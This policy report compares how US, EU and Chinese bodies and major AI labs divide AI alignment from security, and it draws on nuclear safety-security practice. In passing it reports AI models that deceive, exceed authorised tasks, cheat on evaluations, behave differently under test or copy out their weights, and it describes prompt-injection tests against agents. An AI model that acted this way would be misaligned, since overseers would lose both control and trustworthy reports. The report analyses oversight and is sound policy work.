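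## How do the United States, the European Union and China divide the work?

The United States, the European Union and China all handle AI safety and AI security largely together, and none fully protects alignment. The European Union comes closest, because its code of practice requires AI developers to assess loss of control as a risk. The American centre works mainly on security and on competition with China. Chinese policy uses one word for both safety and security, but official documents discuss loss of control.

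### An American institute with three names

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reported Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He also said the centre would make sure commercial AI systems remained secure.

The centre was renamed again in late 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The first renaming came with a new mandate, but the second followed an order to the whole government, so it is not evidence of a change in the centre's own priorities.

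| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | The centre since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help industry test AI systems and make them secure |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons |
| Foreign AI | Not a main focus | Assess rival countries' systems, including for hidden backdoors |
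| International role | Bring national safety institutes together | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and promote American standards |

The right-hand column follows the mandate in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre. The mandate does not include alignment or loss of control. The closest item is the duty to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but this applies only to adversaries' systems, so it would not cover an American model that hid a goal from its own developer.

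Some supporters of the old institute were not alarmed. In an article for an advocacy group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". That is partly right, because the institute had no large public alignment programme to cut. Its first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, was a well-known alignment researcher, but its main draft guidance was about preventing misuse, and its 2024 joint tests with the British institute concentrated on dangerous capabilities. However, the renaming did remove the broad safety mission, under which alignment work could have grown.

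The new mandate also creates a conflict that the old one largely avoided. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, only two of them about security. The others were spreading the use of AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to use American AI, and tracking competition with China. A finding that a leading American model was misaligned would work against these goals by making the model harder to sell abroad. The conflict resembles the one at the Atomic Energy Commission, but it is milder because the centre does not regulate anyone.

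### What has the centre tested?

The centre's main published evaluations since the renaming have all been of Chinese models.

| Published | Models | What the centre tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, security and adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Abilities in five fields, and cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General abilities, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against misuse |
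| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking skill, jointly with the British institute |

Much of this work assesses whose models are ahead. The first evaluation compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and GovConExec's *NIST Review* reported that the Chinese models lagged. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro lagged by about eight months. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

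The most detailed safety and security tests are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The centre placed malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to see whether an attacker could take over an AI agent that read them. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. The centre also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks to develop working attacks on software, and the model never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

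None of these evaluations has a section on alignment. The hijacking tests measure whether an outsider can take control of a model, and the refusal tests measure whether a user can misuse it. A model that secretly pursued a goal of its own could do well on both. By contrast, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants.

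The centre has come closer to alignment in a post on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is a failure to do what the evaluators intended. But the main purpose of catching cheating is to get accurate scores, and a centre could do that without studying why models cheat.

The centre may also do more than its published record shows, because it has access to American models too. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. Some of the work with companies is clearly about security. CyberScoop reported that cooperation with OpenAI uncovered two flaws that could have let an attacker control computers through the company's agent. The unpublished work may include alignment tests, but outsiders cannot treat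 that possibility as evidence that the centre has an alignment programme.

### A name for loss-of-control incidents

In October 2026 the centre took its clearest step towards alignment, in guidance written with two security agencies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. So if an attacker hijacks an agent with a hidden instruction, the agent's resulting behaviour is not the primary cause of a control incident.

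The agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a system or information. One event can be both, so investigators don't have to choose between the labels. For example, the Hugging Face break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

However, the definition covers only agents that exceed their limits, so it could miss one that stays within them but does something its operator would not have wanted. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police is a possible example. The ten practices are also voluntary, so a company can ignore them.

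A broader NIST report the following month covered both accidents and attacks. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report includes cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST based the report on a workshop in May that more than 400 people attended. A common process helps while the cause of an incident is unknown, as long as investigators keep the case open after restoring the affected systems.

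### The American centre in late 2026

The centre has had little stability or money to build an alignment team. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

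Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. More money might not help alignment if the White House mainly wanted tests of Chinese models.

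The centre still publishes some research, although ABC News says that it has stopped and that Congress began asking why in August. NIST's list of the centre's work includes the October guidance and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August. In late November the centre released a draft on measuring "uplift", broadly the extra help that people get from AI with a task, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it. Congress may still have good reason to ask about tests of American models, because the recent publications are mostly guidance or evaluations of Chinese models.

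Control over US AI policy has moved closer to the intelligence agencies. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that Clayton will lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. An intelligence chief is well placed to judge foreign threats but has less reason to know how training can give a model the wrong goals. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, so it is hard to tell how much weight the White House gives alignment.

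### Europe's separate duties in one chapter

The European Union puts safety and security in one document but gives companies separate duties for each. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. The code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

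| Duty under the code | Theft | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the four risks | Only as a route to them | Yes | Yes |
| Safety measures | No | Yes, for example training a model to refuse requests | Yes, for example defences against a model that undermines its safeguards |
| Security measures | Yes | Mainly to stop people misusing stolen models | Yes, where a model could copy itself out or commit sabotage |
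| Report serious incidents | Yes | If it causes serious harm | If it causes serious harm or a model copies out its weights |

The code mostly separates safety from security by the direction of harm. It counts safeguards against weapons requests as safety, even though the user means harm, and protection of the model's weights as security. A European "safety" team could therefore spend all its time on misuse, and finding out how much alignment work it does would require looking at its projects.

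The code uses both disciplines for misaligned models, and comes close to classifying misalignment as a safety problem while restricting the model like an insider. It lists misalignment with human intent as a possible source of loss of control, so alignment is relevant to the risk assessment. Its security measures treat a model that might copy itself out as an insider threat.

The code's weakness is that it lets a company choose how to reduce the risk. If the company can show that monitoring and restrictions make loss of control acceptably unlikely, it does not have to find out why its model misbehaves. That is reasonable for a regulator, which should care about results, but it leaves the cause of the misbehavior in place for the next model.

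The Commission's AI Office oversees these duties. The Commission's 2024 plan for the office included more than 140 staff and a unit for AI safety, separate from the one for regulation and compliance. The safety unit covers all the systemic risks of advanced models, so it may not have anyone who specialises in alignment. In 2025, the Commission set aside money for loss of control within a tender of about €9 million for outside technical help. That is a small sum, but a cyberattack would not automatically redirect the contract to security work.

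Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that has not signed the code must still meet the law's requirements by other means. After four months, it is too early to judge whether the office will pursue a poor assessment of misalignment as firmly as the theft of a model. A small office might be tempted to start with theft because it would be easier to prove.

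### One word in Chinese and Russian

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translators choose between the English words according to context. The Chinese committee that published the country's AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 has "cybersecurity" in its English name, but the Chinese names of the committee and the framework both use *anquan*. An English reader might therefore think that a security body had taken on a safety task, an impression the Chinese names would not give.

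The framework combines accidents and attacks in the same way. Its list of risks from models and algorithms includes unreliable output, poor robustness and bias, which can occur without an attacker, as well as theft, tampering and adversarial attacks. A developer who followed the whole list would address both kinds of risk, but one with limited money could work only on attacks and still truthfully say it was improving *anquan*.

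China's official policy covers loss of control, even though Chinese uses one word for both safety and security. The 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. A second version in September 2025 added the prevention of loss of control to its guiding principles. However, the framework is guidance and does not make anyone responsible for researching the risk. China's counterpart to other countries' AI institutes, formed in 2025, is an association of existing research organisations, so responsibility for alignment is spread among them.

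The nuclear industry has already dealt with this language problem. In Chinese, the IAEA uses *he anquan* for nuclear safety and *he anbao* for nuclear security, where *anbao* suggests guarding and protection. In Russian, it adds the word for "physical" to distinguish nuclear security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* similarly argues for separate Chinese terms in AI. Separate terms would let an official ask how much of an *anquan* budget goes to safety and how much to security, though they would not create separate teams.

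### Why negotiators need the distinction

Unclear terms matter more when rival governments negotiate. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how nuclear powers shared techniques for making nuclear weapons safer and more secure. Safety techniques help prevent accidental detonation, while security techniques, such as coded locks, help prevent theft or unauthorised use. Ding found that safety techniques were easier to share with rivals, so negotiators needed to distinguish clearly between the two.

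One likely reason is that the details of a lock help anyone who wants to defeat it, while knowing how to stop a weapon from exploding in a fire gives a rival less of an advantage. Political relations also affect what governments will share. The evidence comes from a few governments with secret weapons programmes, whereas companies develop most advanced AI.

The finding still suggests that AI talks between the United States and China could begin with warnings about models that escaped their developers' control, or results about training methods that cause misalignment. The two countries could exchange these without describing how companies protect their weights. The early-warning convention that followed Chernobyl is a precedent. If the agenda listed only *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, one side might expect to discuss accidents while the other prepared to refuse questions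 about its cyber defences.

The line will not always be in the same place for AI, however. An alignment technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better weapon or a more profitable product. Some security information is harmless to share, such as the fact that a widely used program needs an urgent update. Negotiators would do better to ask, for each item, what a rival could do with it. They could use the distinction between safety and security to sort the items initially, and start from the American definition of a control incident when drafting the wording.

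### Does alignment have its own duty, team or budget?

| | Named duty | Team | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, only voluntary guidance on control incidents | None named in the centre's mandate | None known within the centre's $10 million |
| European Union | Partly, since the code requires companies to assess loss of control | A safety unit that covers all systemic risks | Some money for outside work on loss of control |
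| China | No, but official guidance names loss of control | No single team, as several organisations share the work | No known figure |

Europe does best on this test, mainly because companies that have signed the code must include loss of control in their risk assessments. Europe does not necessarily have the most alignment expertise. The British institute has its own alignment team, and the American centre has tested more models in public than the AI Office has. But a named duty can survive a change of director or a shift in political interest more easily than an informal research project.

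The United States could improve its position without creating a new body, because its centre already has a definition of control incidents and agreements to test American models. If the centre's mandate also required it to test whether those models exceed their instructions, and to publish how many staff do this testing, Congress could see when security work had begun to displace it.

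## How do AI companies oversee safety and security together?

The largest AI companies oversee safety and security through the same committees and policies, but different teams do the daily work. OpenAI has one board committee for both. Anthropic has one policy with separate goals for alignment, misuse and the protection of model weights. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for security, but those reasons apply to only part of alignment work. In three decisions from autumn 2026, two companies accepted delays over alignment as well as security, but neither has published what the delays cost.

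### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that it did so less than ten days after dissolving its Superalignment team, which was dedicated to studying how to control AI far more capable than people, and moving the remaining members to other research teams. The committee did not replace that team, because it reviews decisions rather than doing research.

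OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee at first included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. After a 90-day review, OpenAI made it an independent board committee without him. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names four members: Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Nakasone joined after the committee was created and gave it a prominent security specialist.

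OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on safety tests before each major release. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until OpenAI addresses the committee's concerns. It also approves the criteria for launching a model, which OpenAI planned to combine in an "integrated safety and security framework". OpenAI did not say whether the committee could also stop a training run or the use of a model inside the company, where a misaligned model could do harm before any release.

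Kolter said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the article's examples range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. The committee's four directors could easily spend most of their meetings on whichever of these issues was in the news.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded an alignment nonprofit, and later worked at the US government's AI centre. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced his appointment. The committee now belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees practices across all of OpenAI. Christiano is a member of that board but a non-voting observer on the company's board.

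This arrangement should make it easier to put safety before profit, because the Foundation is a charity. But the Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so a costly delay would reduce its wealth.

### Anthropic's separate goals

Anthropic divides the work more visibly. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, has separate headings for security (preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of Anthropic's models), safeguards (preventing dangerous use of them), alignment (keeping the models from causing harm on their own) and policy.

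According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's alignment team develops methods for training Claude to be honest and harmless, and tests whether it stays that way. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a second team that studies what models can do in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous work.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff and models involves all three kinds of work. By 1 January 2027, the company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of theft and of employees or models tampering with training. The plan therefore covers models as possible insider threats. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, puts model-weight security in the chapter on misalignment, as one way to block a model's harmful actions.

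Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above the teams and elects most of the company's board. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. These powers cover both safety and security.

In October 2026, Anthropic added security goals for its data centres and computing platforms to the roadmap. It also retired the roadmap's only alignment goal, which was to uphold Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. This left the roadmap with dated goals for security, safeguards, monitoring and policy, but none for alignment.

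Anthropic said it had left out an alignment goal because it needed time to work out which goals would be most useful, although the omission looks like crowding out. It had carried out most of its earlier alignment goal, but had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, which was part of that goal, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Six weeks after giving this explanation, Anthropic announced that it was moving more staff to alignment, so the missing goal is not good evidence of less alignment work.

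Anthropic's misuse goal had a clear test. The company had promised an internal system for finding jailbreaks that would outperform outsiders competing for rewards. It tested the system on eight questions against three generations of filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and Anthropic declared the goal complete ahead of schedule. Alignment offers few tests that clear, and in the two-task model, unclear results put a task at risk.

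### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse, AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment. When a model nears a threshold for a dangerous capability, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council can review the company's response plan. The company called its approach to misalignment exploratory, which suggests it considered its methods for misuse more settled.

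At Microsoft, the senior executives responsible for AI governance, or people they appoint, decide whether to deploy a model with high-risk abilities under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025. The framework tracks three abilities: helping to make weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and advanced autonomy. It does not list misalignment as a separate risk, although misalignment would do more damage in a highly autonomous model. Microsoft's 2026 draft code of conduct comes closer to addressing alignment because it covers how models should behave.

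| Company | Who oversees both | Protection from misuse and from theft | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A committee of the Foundation's board | Separate measures with shared thresholds | Has its own list of safeguards |
| Anthropic | The board and the trust | One argument that must cover both | Has its own threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Separate measures for each threshold | Covered, but as exploratory work |
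| Microsoft | Senior executives | Separate measures with shared thresholds | Covered partly, under advanced autonomy |

The OpenAI row draws on the company's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. OpenAI set up the Safety Advisory Group, a group of staff that examines the evidence about a model and advises the company's leaders.

### Shared or separate thresholds?

A threshold in these policies is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Companies protect models in two main ways. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from a model, for instance by blocking requests about weapons. Security measures stop people from stealing or altering the model.

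In 2024 Anthropic had separate requirements for safety and security, called Deployment Standards and Security Standards. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, combines them. Under it, once a model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should show that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights makes a catastrophe significantly more likely.

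A combined test makes sense because someone can cause the harm either by stealing the model and removing its filters or by asking the deployed model for help, however well its servers are guarded. Google DeepMind instead recommends a specific level of security for each threshold and considers deployment safeguards separately, which has the advantage of keeping weak security visible even when the filters are strong.

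Anthropic has a separate threshold for misalignment. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for "subterfuge", so that sabotage by the systems is plausible. The developer should then argue that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It can cite restrictions and monitoring, which are security methods, and evidence that the systems are not inclined to deceive people.

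Anthropic's promises about misalignment are weaker than its promises about weapons. For weapons, it promises to keep specific protections in place, including filters, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and security controls, whereas for misalignment it promises to describe the models, its monitoring and the level of risk in its reports. The difference is understandable, because the company has working filters but no proven method of alignment. Still, an outsider could catch Anthropic breaking its weapons promises much more easily than its misalignment promises.

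### One threshold from trigger to consequence

Anthropic has already reached one of its most demanding thresholds, which concerns AI that automates AI research. Models meet this threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause.

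In the policy, "double" the rate of progress means two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Double the rate would then be an 81-fold improvement in one year (9 × 9), rather than an 18-fold one.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The policy lists what the company planned to have in place by then.

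| Plan | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finish ambitious security research projects | Both "broadly achieved" in October, by Anthropic's account |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Assess alignment systematically | Under way, but the related goal was retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outsiders can | Completed in October |
| Publish risk reports with outside review | METR had reviewed the August report |

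The table makes the security projects look more complete than they were. In one, Anthropic built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, mostly to learn how much slower its staff would work. It gave less attention to the corresponding physical controls, such as building security. In the other, it built a tool to check that a model's output came from a particular set of weights.

The policy also describes what every developer should achieve at this threshold. Security should withstand almost any attacker, including most state-backed ones, which roughly matches the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels. Even a malicious chief executive should not be able to use the models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also make a strong case that nobody has trained the models, on purpose or by accident, to have dangerous goals. If the models did much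 of the safety research, the developer should consider whether the models manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards if other developers don't. Until February 2026, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. Crossing the threshold therefore obliged Anthropic to do more work and publish more about it, but not to stop training.

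### The commercial argument for security

A company has strong business reasons to protect its weights. A competitor that stole them would get a product without paying to develop it, and business customers might stop sending the company confidential data after a break-in. Measures against misuse can also help sales. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a service that monitors for misuse without keeping customers' data.

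The worst alignment failures are different because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company can lose only what it owns, however much damage its model does. The hypothetical figures below describe a company worth $100 billion.

| | Theft of weights | Misalignment disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Loss to the company | $5 billion | $100 billion |
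| Loss to everyone, including the company | $10 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Most the company would pay each year to remove the risk | $50 million | $1 billion |
| What removing it is worth to everyone | $100 million | $20 billion |

The company would pay for half of the worthwhile security but only a twentieth of the worthwhile alignment work. It would still spend more on alignment in total, so alignment can have the larger budget and still be underfunded. The result also depends on how likely the company thinks a disaster is. If its managers put the chance at one in 10,000, they would pay at most $10 million a year to prevent it.

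A good reply is that companies also lose customers when their models are unreliable. A business will not keep paying for an agent that deletes files, cheats on coding tasks or lies about having finished. Alignment work that prevents these faults pays for itself, and a company that did none would soon have no product that customers would buy.

The reply works for faults that customers notice, but less well for a model that behaves properly in ordinary use yet would sabotage safety research, or for one that acts differently when it suspects a test. A company could satisfy its customers by training away the visible symptoms without fixing the cause.

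Business reasons do not cover all security work, either. Ordinary precautions against criminals are worth the money to almost any company, but protection against the most capable governments slows down the company's own researchers, and filters against biological weapons sometimes block legitimate scientists. In both security and alignment, whether a company has business reasons to take a precaution therefore depends on who would suffer the loss.

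Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can reward safety more widely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few of these messages, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice. This could help alignment in particular, because researchers can recognise good alignment work that customers never see. Amodei gives no figures, and accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is also "very real".

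The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but doubts how much it proves. Applicants to Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so competitors may get a false idea of what matters to recruits. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company.

### Three decisions in 2026

Two companies held back models in autumn 2026, for different reasons.

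| Decision | Main concern | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment | A release planned for October |
| Anthropic delays its next training run | Weight security and alignment | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic holds back general releases | Misuse | Sales, but no published figure |

OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model is the clearest case of alignment problems stopping a product. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it may have gone only a month or so without a new flagship model. It has not said how much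 it spent on the shelved model.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the agent fits both sides of the commercial argument. It counts against the view that companies act only on security, since nobody had stolen or attacked anything. But customers would also have noticed an agent that deceived them and exceeded its instructions, so OpenAI had business reasons to withhold it. A better test of motive would be whether a company withholds a model that customers liked in trials and whose only failing was signs of hidden misalignment.

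Anthropic announced its two decisions on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was mainly meant to give the company time to better protect the new model's weights and better align the model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Nobody outside the company can tell whether either concern alone would have been enough to cause it.

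Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up half its lead. Investors did not seem worried, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. That is weak evidence that safety pays, since the company had been listed for less than two weeks and there were rumours that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

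The delay may have improved safety less than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, mainly because other research continued, though that estimate is probably slightly low. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new model to improve the next. Lifland expected this wait to have a larger effect if the company continued it, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates cover only how soon dangerous AI arrives and leave out whatever Anthropic's staff manage to fix in the six weeks.

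The third decision, which Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, was to stop the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei tied the pause to better filters against misuse. The pause probably costs Anthropic more in the short term than the training delay, because it affects models the company could otherwise start selling. The harm it is meant to prevent would fall mostly on outsiders, so protecting trade secrets cannot explain this security measure.

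Concern for its reputation could partly explain both of Anthropic's decisions. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Such pressure gives a company reason to take visible steps on alignment, even if its customers have not asked for them.

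### How many people work on each?

None of the four companies appears to publish current figures for staff or computing power that separate alignment from security. Anthropic comes closest with its account of staff transfers. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

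The people Anthropic moved came from building models, so neither alignment nor security had to give up staff to the other. Within a company, both may compete for staff more with product development than with each other. But Anthropic did not say how many people went to each of the four areas, so if 150 moved, alignment could have gained 20 or 100.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount, according to people familiar with its work. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after making the pledge.

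In September 2024, Microsoft reported that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on a company-wide programme to make its products more secure. Most of that work has nothing to do with protecting AI models, so the figure would be a poor comparison with the number of people working on alignment, even if Microsoft disclosed that number.

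## How can one body keep the two distinct and settle clashes?

One body can keep safety and security distinct by giving each its own specialists and having both sides review any change that could affect the other's work. Someone who leads neither side can settle any remaining disputes. Nuclear plants already use joint reviews, and the method would need few changes for AI. But reviews take staff time, and they don't stop one side from taking the other's money or people, so each side's budget and staff need separate protection.

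### Physical clashes in nuclear plants

The best-known clash between security and safety is over barriers that keep out the fire brigade or block an escape route, but the IAEA's safety advisers listed several others in 2010. Guards need firing positions, but a gunfight could damage safety equipment in the line of fire. A layout that funnels attackers towards the guards can also slow safety staff who need to reach the same area. Heavy bunkers make equipment harder to attack, but also harder to inspect and maintain.

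Safety work can weaken security too. Electricians who cut the power to an area for repairs may also switch off its cameras, so the plant needs a substitute, such as extra guards, until the power is back. Experts writing for the IAEA in 2024 added that a new electrical conduit can leave a hole in a security barrier, and that attackers could use construction machines left on a site. Such weaknesses may last only a few days, but an attacker could be waiting for them, and a reviewer who looked only at drawings of the finished plant would miss them.

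Other measures serve both aims, as the containment walls do. Passive safety systems, which need little or no human action, leave fewer opportunities for mistakes and are harder to tamper with. Access controls keep unqualified staff away from radiation and intruders away from equipment. In an evacuation, staff can also use the entry records to confirm that everyone has left.

A design change can sometimes resolve a clash by serving both safety and security. WENRA's regulators suggest a mechanical backup for electrically controlled doors, which might have helped the operator who got stuck in a stairway at Surry. A fire exit can open freely from the inside and sound an alarm when someone uses it. Its designers need to know about both fires and intruders, which is the main argument for involving both disciplines early.

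### The nuclear procedure

The procedure starts when someone proposes a change to a plant's equipment, layout or working methods. Safety and security specialists each check how it would affect their own field, during the work and afterwards. The 2024 experts recommended a checklist that includes explicit questions about security, because the engineers who manage changes may not recognise a security weakness. WENRA's regulators want both disciplines involved from the design of a change to its completion. They also want staff to be able to suggest practical alternatives to measures that particularly affect them, so that reviewers have options besides yes or no.

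If the specialists find a conflict, they look for a solution that satisfies both safety and security. The 2010 advisers thought this would work in many cases. Where it does not, they recommended choosing the option with the lowest overall risk to the public. Neither discipline automatically takes priority under this rule, so a small loss of security is acceptable if it prevents a larger safety risk, and vice versa.

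Settling a clash is difficult because someone has to compare the risk of an accident with the risk of an attack. The 2024 experts suggested using a common measure of risk. But estimates of attack risk are often poor, so a common measure is more useful for getting both sides to answer the same question than for calculating an exact answer.

Joint exercises test whether the arrangements work under pressure. In the 2010 advisers' example, attackers enter a plant and try to cause an accident. The guards lead at first, but the reactor operators soon have to deal with the damage, and observers check that neither group is making the other's job harder. The 2024 experts pointed out that such exercises may not test the guards fairly. The safety staff need a release of radiation to deal with, so the organisers usually have to assume that the guards have failed.

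In an emergency, one chain of command at the plant makes the decisions. Police or soldiers from outside should consult the operator before they act, because they may not know which equipment keeps the reactor cool. The advisers accepted that there will sometimes be no time to consult. They wanted plants to identify such situations in advance, as far as possible, and write procedures for them.

Some evidence favours joint reviews. One regulator always involves both safety and security specialists when it assesses changes to a plant, and visiting experts on IAEA review missions praised this as very effective. That is an informed opinion, but not a comparison with regulators that review changes separately.

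### The American rule

The NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.58) makes this kind of review a legal duty. Before the operator of a US reactor changes the plant or its security, it must assess and manage any harm the change could do to safety, security or the site's emergency plan. According to FindLaw's online copy of the rule, the duty covers both planned and unplanned activities, including repairs, new procedures, restrictions on access and changes to security staff's assignments.

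If the operator finds a potential conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and take steps to maintain both safety and security. The rule does not specify who decides or how to choose between the two if the operator cannot fully protect both.

The rule is part of the security regulations that the NRC overhauled in March 2009. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) turned measures the agency had ordered after the 2001 attacks into general rules and added several new requirements. Plants had been strengthening their security since the attacks, and new barriers and guard posts are the kind of change most likely to get in the way of safety staff.

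Inspection findings would be the best test of how well the rule works, particularly cases where a change caused harm because nobody had reviewed it. The number of conflicts that plants report would be harder to interpret, because a high number could mean that a plant plans its changes carelessly or that it reviews them carefully.

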